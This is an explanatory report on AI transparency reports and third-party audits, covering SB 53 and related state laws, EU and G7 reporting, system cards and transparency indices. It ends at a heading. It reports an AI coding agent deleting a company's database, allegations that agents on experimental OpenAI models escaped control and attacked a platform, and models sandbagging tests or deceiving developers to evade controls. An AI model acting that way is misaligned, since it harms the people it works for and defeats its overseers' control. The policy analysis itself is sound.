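# Transparency reports and third-party audits of AI developers

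## Deployment risk and why outsiders cannot see it

A transparency report is a public document that an AI developer issues with a new model. It describes the model's uses, its limits and the results of the developer's risk assessments. A third-party audit is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, by an auditor who sees information that the public does not. Both address the same problem. A company that releases an AI model knows far more about what might go wrong with it than the people who buy, insure or regulate it, or who have to live with its effects.

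Deployment risk is the chance that a model causes harm once people outside the developer can use it, and that the developer suffers legal and commercial losses as a result. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to their models, which other firms build into coding assistants, customer-service bots and office software. A weakness in one model can therefore appear in many products whose makers had no part in training it.

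### Four kinds of deployment risk

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks that an auditor should examine into four kinds. The paper is both a proposal and a study, and several of its 48 authors work for organisations that test AI systems.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then threaten to publish it unless they paid.

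An AI system can cause harm without anyone misusing it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up whose software runs rental businesses. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the data in nine seconds with a single command to the hosting company Railway, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, reports that the agent misinterpreted a routine task and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The press account is based on what PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X.

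Security failures include stealing a model, tampering with it, and leaking customer data. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a software bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

The remaining kind is harm to users that arises from interacting with the system, such as emotional dependence, psychosis or self-harm. Brundage and colleagues call these "emergent social phenomena". In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware rebuked OpenAI after the suicide of a teenager whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him.

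Brundage and colleagues tested their list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The four kinds covered every incident except those that involved specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little damage. The researchers deliberately left out slower changes that nobody can trace to one company's decision, such as people losing skills when they let machines do their analysis.

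### The information gap

The public knows about the extortion campaign because Anthropic chose to report it, about the deleted database because a founder complained online, and about the teenager's conversations because his parents went to court. No general system revealed these cases, and nobody outside the companies can say how many similar ones have not been made public.

A developer knows which tests it ran, on which version of the model, and what happened in the runs that went badly. It also knows which safeguards are switched on and has logs showing who tried to get around them. An outsider who has only the product, and sees a chatbot refuse a dangerous question, cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking the answer. The difference matters because a determined attacker may find a way past a filter. Company publications do not settle such doubts. Brundage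 and colleagues found that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to judge whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

The lack of information affects each group of outsiders differently. A hospital choosing between two models cannot compare their error rates on its own kind of work without running trials, which it may not have the staff for. An insurer cannot price the risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" for regulators, in which making rules too early may entrench bad policy and making them too late may leave people exposed. Members of the public bear part of the risk too, often without having any dealings with the developer.

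The gap between what developers and outsiders know about deployment risk will probably widen. Developers use some models only inside the company and give selected customers versions with fewer restrictions, so outsiders can't learn about these systems by testing the public product. Developers also withhold details that would help criminals. As systems grow more complex, observers can learn less from a system's final answer about how the system reached it, and a capable model may perform badly on purpose during a test.

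But developers have blind spots too, and publishing what they know does not reveal risks they never looked for. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink inside companies, the difficulty of foreseeing how outsiders will use a product, and commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a release early.

### Two sellers with the same claim

Suppose two developers sell models that look identical to a business customer. Either model is worth $100 a year to the customer if nothing goes wrong. The careful developer spends $10 per customer on testing and safeguards, and its model causes no accidents. The careless developer spends nothing, and its model costs the average customer $20 a year in accidents. Both claim on their websites, "We test our models rigorously before release." These figures are invented and leave out all other costs.

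Customers would pay $100 for one model and $80 for the other if they could tell them apart. If they cannot, and they think each developer is equally likely to be the careful one, they will pay $90 for either.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on care, per customer | $10 | $0 |
| Earnings if customers can tell | $100 − $10 = $90 | $80 |
| Earnings if customers cannot tell | $90 − $10 = $80 | $90 |

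Being careful is profitable only when customers can see it. When they cannot, both developers receive the same price, so the one that tests earns $10 less than the other, whatever customers believe. If the careful developer stops testing, customers will eventually expect accidents from every developer. The price then falls to $80 and both developers earn $80, which is less than the careful one could have earned if its care had been visible.

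Economists call this adverse selection, and the classic account is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the used-car market. Brundage and colleagues see the same problem in AI, where less cautious companies can "make similar claims at lower expense".

The example leaves out some protection that exists in real markets. Companies sell to the same customers year after year, and a product that keeps failing loses buyers and attracts lawsuits. These pressures work tolerably well against frequent, visible faults but badly against a rare disaster that comes years after the sale. Laws against false advertising help only a little, because "rigorously" has no agreed meaning and the careless developer may even believe its own claim.

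In other respects, the example understates the problem. It counts only harm to the buyer, but a firm that wants help with its invoices has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks on somebody else, however good the firm's information is. One company's failure can also hurt its competitors. After the 2008 scandal over contaminated milk in China, distrust spread to other producers and lasted for years. A careful developer can therefore pay for its own precautions and still lose business because of a rival's accident.

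### Disclosure and auditing

One remedy is to require developers to publish which tests they ran and what they found, so that customers can compare more than general claims about testing. California's legislators made reporting compulsory because, although leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, according to the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

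Disclosure has limits. Some of the information is a trade secret, and a full description of a safeguard can show people how to defeat it. California therefore lets developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The remaining text is still the company's own account of itself, and many test results mean little to readers without technical training.

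In an audit, the developer shows records it cannot publish to an outsider, who promises to keep them secret and publishes a conclusion. Investors rely on financial auditors in a similar way. In the example above, suppose an audit costs $3 per customer and only the careful developer can pass it. Customers who see the result will pay $100 again, and the careful developer keeps $87, more than the $80 it could earn by giving up on safety. If the careless developer could also pass, customers would still be unable to tell the two apart, and each developer would have spent $3 per customer on the audit.

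Much therefore depends on the auditor, because outsiders now have to trust it instead of the developer. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a badly designed scheme could miss the most serious risks, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

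### Evaluation, verification and audit

Writers on AI use several terms for outside scrutiny, often interchangeably, but the differences matter when judging what a check has established. CDT uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover them all.

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with malicious software. An evaluation is any testing or analysis of a model, system or practice, by anyone, such as sending the model a thousand of these requests and counting the refusals. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. A verifier would want to know how the developer got the 99 percent figure, whether it tested the version it later sold, and whether the requests resembled those of real criminals. A third-party audit goes further by comparing the company's claims and practices with stated criteria, using non-public information. An auditor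 might ask whether the developer followed its own published rules when it decided that 99 percent was good enough, and who inside the company could have rejected that decision. An assurance level is a statement of how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, which depends on the auditor's access, time and methods.

A separate set of labels from product certification describes who does the checking. In a first-party check, the developer examines its own work. In a second-party check, a customer examines a supplier's work, such as a bank testing a chatbot before signing a contract. In a third-party check, someone independent of both the supplier and the customer examines the work.

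Most outside testing of AI models is third-party evaluation and falls short of an audit. A laboratory can do excellent work measuring how much a model knows about dangerous viruses without examining whether the developer keeps its promises. Insurers are hard to classify as third parties because they take no part in the sale but lose money if the product fails.

### What the law counts as a frontier model and a catastrophic risk

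Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 and became the first state to require third-party audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The Illinois law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later. Because developers sell nationwide, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

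California's text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York originally defined large developers by computing power and then adopted California's revenue test. Only large frontier developers have to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

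A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these:

- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
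- escape from the control of the developer or the user.

Legislators excluded from the definition of catastrophic risk information that people can readily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York's law also excludes a fall in a company's share price from property damage. California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but its review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

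These laws cover only part of deployment risk. None of the four cases described earlier would qualify as a catastrophe under them. A human criminal directed the extortion, the database belonged to one small company, the ChatGPT leak injured nobody, and the suicide was a single death of a kind the laws do not list. Brundage and colleagues judge that the California and New York laws partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, fully cover information security, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence and self-harm. Their judgement on security looks generous, because California's law requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but has no matching requirement for customers' data. A developer could meet every reporting duty in these three laws without disclosing how its chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager.

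## What a transparency report contains

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish seven basic items with each new model. Large frontier developers must also publish four summaries about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois copied both lists almost word for word.

### Seven basic items

Under the law's text in AGORA, a transparency report must contain:

- the developer's website;
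- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text, images or audio;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

The seven items could fit on one page, and none of them covers how well or how safely the model works. Most are plain facts, but developers have more discretion in how they describe intended uses and restrictions. A developer can write that its model is for general help with writing, coding and analysis, and link to a usage policy for the rest. A hospital reading that report would not learn whether anyone had tried the model on medical notes.

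A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to include anything more in its report. In both California and New York, the fines also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that publishes nothing breaks the law but doesn't risk those fines.

### Four summaries from large developers

A large frontier developer must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under its frontier AI framework;
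- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model.

These summaries make sense only alongside the framework, the company's own set of rules for catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above a threshold, the review that precedes a release, and the security of unreleased model weights. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. Suppose one company's rules require a two-day trial with human volunteers before each release, and another's require a multiple-choice quiz about viruses. Both companies can truthfully report that they followed their frameworks, though the trial reveals far more about the danger than the quiz.

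The law does not define "summary," set a minimum length, or require the developer to name its tests or give scores. The developer in the earlier example, whose model refuses 99 percent of requests for malicious software, could leave out that figure and write only that it had tested the safeguards and found the remaining risk acceptable. A developer that used no outside evaluators only has to say so, and one that did use them does not have to publish their conclusions.

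Some developers disclose much more than that. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the outside testing group Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model. The card was published in May 2025, before SB 53 became law.

### When a developer must publish

A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The developer's framework must explain how it decides that a change is substantial, so the developer largely determines which changes require a report. Developers update models often, and a series of small changes could alter a model's behaviour without ever leading to a new report.

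Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside tester or using it inside the company does not count, so a developer can run a model internally for months before having to publish anything about it.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

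The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, that July. It also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models while experimenting with them, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI would have owed no transparency report on these versions because it was testing them internally. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which are older and broader than SB 53.

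SB 53 separately requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident that hurts nobody counts only if it does damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raised the catastrophic risk. Deception during a test that the developer designed to provoke it does not count.

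The public will see these incidents only in aggregate. The office will publish an annual report without company names, beginning on January 1, 2027.

### Redactions and false statements

A developer that redacts part of a report to protect trade secrets or security must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not assign anyone to compare the two versions, so a reader could not tell whether a redaction hides an embarrassing result or instructions for making a weapon. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in July, would require an outside verifier to check whether redactions comply with that state's law.

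SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a software bug inflated the 99 percent refusal rate, publishing the figure would probably be lawful if the developer had no reason to suspect the bug, but much harder to defend if engineers had already reported it.

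Those engineers are often the only people who could know. SB 53 therefore protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report suspected violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously within the company.

Only the attorney general can sue over a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company large enough to face it. The same penalty applies when a large developer fails to follow its own framework, so commitments that were once voluntary are now enforceable.

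A developer complies with the law if the required information appears in a larger document, such as a system card. The law does not require a separate document with a standard layout. Companies therefore don't have to write two reports on the same model, but readers may have to search a long technical document for a release date or a sentence about outside testers.

### What New York and Illinois add

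The transparency report requirements in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 keep California's seven items, four summaries, redaction rules and bans on false statements. The other reporting duties differ more.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the four summaries | Any | Any | Machine-readable |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
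| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| First public report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois penalties, which only that state's attorney general can seek.

New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten subjects, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York's stronger wording gives its attorney general a better argument against a vague framework, though no court has interpreted it yet. New York also gives its new office a say in the schedule for internal-use summaries, while California lets the developer set the schedule.

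Registration requires information about the company but not about its models. A large developer must file its names, addresses and contact people, and if it is privately held, it must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. New York will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

Pozza and colleagues note that the new office sits within New York's Department of Financial Services and can write rules. The statute allows it to consider additional publication requirements, including information about what happened after a critical incident. New York could therefore expand its list without another vote in the legislature, whereas California would need a new law.

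Illinois requires machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". Most system cards are long documents that people have to read one at a time. If developers published each test's name, the model version, the threshold and the score as structured data, a researcher could use a short program to compare twenty releases and see when a company had dropped a test. But the law does not define "machine-readable" or specify which fields a file must contain. A paragraph saying the risk was acceptable would be no more informative in a data file than on a web page. The seven basic items do not have to be machine-readable.

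The Illinois reporting duty appears to start when the law takes effect in 2027, but the state does not require a framework until January 1, 2028. Until then, a developer's Illinois summaries will have to describe assessments under the framework it already publishes for California.

### European and G7 reports

The European Union also requires a report on each model, but it goes to a regulator. The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Developers that sign the safety chapter send a "model report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The duty covers models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American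 threshold.

The European report has to contain much more than an American one. The developer must explain why it considers the risk of release acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, it must describe the method and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that officials can judge the answers. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, or justify not having used any. Every signatory must assess a set of risks including harmful manipulation, which the three American laws leave out.

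The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, although a developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. Developers may redact the report only on national security law grounds. They must update it when something undermines their reasoning, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European customers may therefore know much less about a model than European officials do, and have to rely on what the developer publishes for California.

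The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework covers an organisation's practices rather than a particular model. It developed from a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has run it since February 2025. Companies volunteer to answer a questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

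These answers can help a reader compare how companies organise their safety work. They are less useful for decisions about a particular product. If a company reports that it tests its advanced systems with outside experts, a customer still does not know whether experts tested the version on sale or what they found.

"Transparency report" also has an older meaning. In 2010, Google began publishing figures on how often governments asked it for users' data or told it to remove material. Other internet companies followed, and many added counts of the posts and accounts they had removed under their own rules. AI developers publish such figures too. OpenAI, for example, reports on government requests for user data, and Anthropic reports how many accounts it has banned. The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of what a model can do, because it depends on how many people misuse the product,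 how well the company detects them and how strict its rules are.

### An Anthropic system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, covers one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help both researchers and attackers. Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A test of the underlying model's knowledge therefore applies to both forms, but a test of Fable's safeguards does not show how Mythos would respond.

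Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, begins with evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities. They cover chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and the risk that the model pursues harmful aims of its own. These evaluations correspond to the summaries of risk assessments and results that the law requires. Anthropic goes beyond the incidents listed in the state's definition of catastrophic risk by assessing automated AI research as a danger in its own right.

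In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new framework also covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons. A reader who wants to know whether the company met its legal duties has to compare the card with both documents.

Anthropic reports some results by comparing one model with another. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, Anthropic similarly judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It also found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

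This saves a company from repeating every test. The reasoning is sound if the older model was assessed correctly, the newer model's safeguards are at least as good, and the comparison covers the dangerous skills in question, since a model can be weaker on average and still better at designing a virus. To check these conditions, a reader has to open the older model's card, and SB 53 would allow a developer to state the conclusion without the supporting detail.

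Anthropic publishes some of the basic items outside its cards, in a summary table for each model on its website's Transparency Hub. Each table includes the model's release date, its modalities, and the services through which customers can use it. The table for Claude Opus 4.7 gives the release date as April 2026, without a day. Under acceptable uses, it only refers readers to the company's general usage policy.

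| Part of Anthropic's published material | Item in the law | Compared with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Website address on the card's cover | Website | Meets it |
| Release date in the Opus 4.7 table | Release date | Thin: month only |
| Acceptable uses in the Opus 4.7 table | Intended uses and restrictions | Thin: a reference to a general policy |
| Evaluations of chemical and biological weapons | Risk assessments and results | Central to the duty |
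| Conclusions drawn from a comparison with an older model | Results | Meets it, but depends on another card |
| Tests of automated AI research | Risk assessments, if the legal framework covers them | Goes beyond the listed incidents |
| Scores for coding and other ordinary skills | None | Goes beyond it |
| Record of corrections after publication | None | Goes beyond it |

A record of corrections helps readers understand why a report changed after publication. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists edits the company made in the days after it published the card in February. Most fix small errors, such as a benchmark score of 70.7 percent that should have been 70.6. One edit changed the description of an earlier promise from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that the new wording matched the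 original commitment. The extra word narrows the promise, so without a changelog, a reader who had saved the first version might have suspected the company of quietly weakening it.

A card can also introduce a change in the rules it applies. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that the card for that model had changed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier threshold was a model that could significantly help people who want to build them. The new one is a model that could substitute for scarce, world-leading experts, which is harder to reach. Anthropic called this a clarification in the card but a revision in the policy. Mowshowitz often criticizes AI companies' safety claims, but the two labels differ regardless of his opinion of the policy. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a material change to its legal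 framework within 30 days, but it does not require the transparency report to state that the model passed under a changed threshold.

### From cyber threat to release decision

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 shows how a developer gets from a threat to a decision. The threat was that the model would help people carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's cybersecurity capability as "High" if the model would remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example because it could automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

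OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach that level, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI was more cautious in its launch announcement, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish and that it was applying the stricter treatment as a precaution.

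The High rating called for safeguards. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use automatically and gave vetted users access to more advanced functions. OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the framework's safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

In its safety report for the model, OpenAI interpreted its own rule as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company has no definitive test of that ability, so it used other tests as proxies and asked internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, for their judgement. They concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI released it.

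The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that this violated the framework and therefore SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with a High cyber rating. It added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also found the rule unambiguous. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that its report had clarified the rule, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

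The public documents were detailed enough for an outsider to notice a possible conflict between OpenAI's rule and its conduct, which is one of the main purposes of publishing them. Outsiders could not determine from them whether the proxy tests were good enough. OpenAI also explained its interpretation of the rule in the report on the model being judged by it, so readers learned of that interpretation only after the decision had been made. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

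SB 53's good-faith exception protects reasonable statements, so it might help OpenAI against a claim that it misled the public about its compliance, but the clause that penalises a large developer for failing to follow its framework has no such exception. If a court found that the framework required the extra safeguards, OpenAI's honest belief that it did not would affect at most the size of the penalty. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

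## What the reports leave out

Two projects have tried to measure how much developers leave out of their public documents. In one, university researchers count the facts that developers make public. In the other, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to grade developers' safety practices.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

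*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

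Seven companies wrote their own submissions, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

The final average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

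The drop from 58 overstates the change because the indicators were different. Fifty-five were new, only nine were the same as before, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some stopped publishing information they had disclosed before. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Disclosure probably declined, though nobody can say by how much.

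Companies earned on average only 15 percent of the available points for describing the properties of their training data, 25 percent for data on usage, 26 percent for computing power and 29 percent for impact after release. Usage figures are far more useful than electricity figures for assessing deployment risk, because a failure that occurs in one of every million conversations happens once a day in a product with a million daily conversations and a thousand times a day in one with a billion. No company published detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

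California's AB 2013, which took effect in 2026, requires developers to describe the data they train on, but it has done little to improve disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) quotes a sentence from OpenAI's short response: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." That sentence does not specify how much of the data is synthetic or where the synthetic data comes from. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services.

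The December 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is still the latest on the project's page. It scored models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has improved reporting.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies from A to F. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. No company scored higher than Anthropic, which received a C+.

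Only five of the nine companies had published a safety framework: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The reviewers found that the thresholds in these frameworks are rarely numerical, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, whose judgement the company cited when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

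The institute found that almost no company had independent experts check its safety evaluations. Several companies hire outside testers, but the reviewers doubted that testers paid by the developer are independent, and some companies disclose little about whether testers are free to publish. None of the companies had run a human uplift trial on the models in the index. These trials measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help than without it.

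Eight companies appear in both indices. Six of them come out in much the same order.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety index, 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both projects rely mainly on what companies publish about themselves. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it often cannot tell whether a company's practices are poor or just poorly disclosed.

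DeepSeek is an exception to the pattern. It finished in the middle group for transparency and disclosed more about its computing power than any company except IBM and Writer, but it got an F for safety and has not published a framework. Although customers can learn a fair amount about how DeepSeek built its model, they can learn very little about what the company does to prevent harm.

The transparency index scores only what companies disclose, so a company earns the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for publishing a reassuring one. It also gets the same zero whether it never tested for a risk or tested and hid the result. IBM's score of 95 means that it answered nearly every question, but its models could still be more dangerous than a rival's.

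The Future of Life Institute comes closer to measuring safety, because one of its six areas covers benchmark results and real incidents. But it gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, which measures agreement with the institute more than product safety. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much any one reviewer affected the result.

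### Tests that nobody can repeat

Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Only IBM released them for a risk evaluation, and no company released them for tests of its safeguards. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a model might score well partly because it was trained on the answers.

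A model's score depends partly on how the company ran the test, though readers tend to treat it as a fact about the model alone and compare it with competitors' scores. Suppose a developer's model refuses 99 percent of requests for malicious software when testers send each request once. If every attempt has the same independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A report that omits the number of attempts makes the safeguard look much stronger than it is.

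A low score on a test of dangerous skills can mislead in the same direction. A reader may conclude that the model cannot do the task when the testers didn't try very hard and, for example, gave it no tools. The institute's reviewers credited Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with serious efforts to draw out their models' full abilities, and called xAI's efforts weak.

### Unnamed testers and missing threat models

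Five companies in the transparency index named the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks, but Alibaba, Google, Meta and xAI did not. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often contain only general references to outside evaluators and little detail about their methods. Testing groups such as METR sometimes publish fuller accounts themselves.

A sentence such as "external experts tested the model" suggests that the experts were satisfied, even if they looked at a single risk for a few days or advised against the release, as Apollo Research did with an early version of Claude Opus 4. If the company doesn't name the experts, readers can't ask them what they found or find out who paid them.

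A threat model is an account of who might cause harm with an AI model, what steps they would take and where the model would help. Without one, a reader cannot judge how relevant a test is to the danger. A company might show that its model writes unconvincing scam emails when the greater worry is that criminals will use it to find flaws in banking software.

A company may also leave a risk out of its report because it never examined it, and readers may then assume the risk is small. The institute's reviewers found no data from xAI on automated AI research and no evaluation of manipulation from Meta. One reviewer complained that developers do not discuss how they choose which risks to test. Eight companies in the transparency index listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only five explained which risk each safeguard was meant to address.

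### Results for another version

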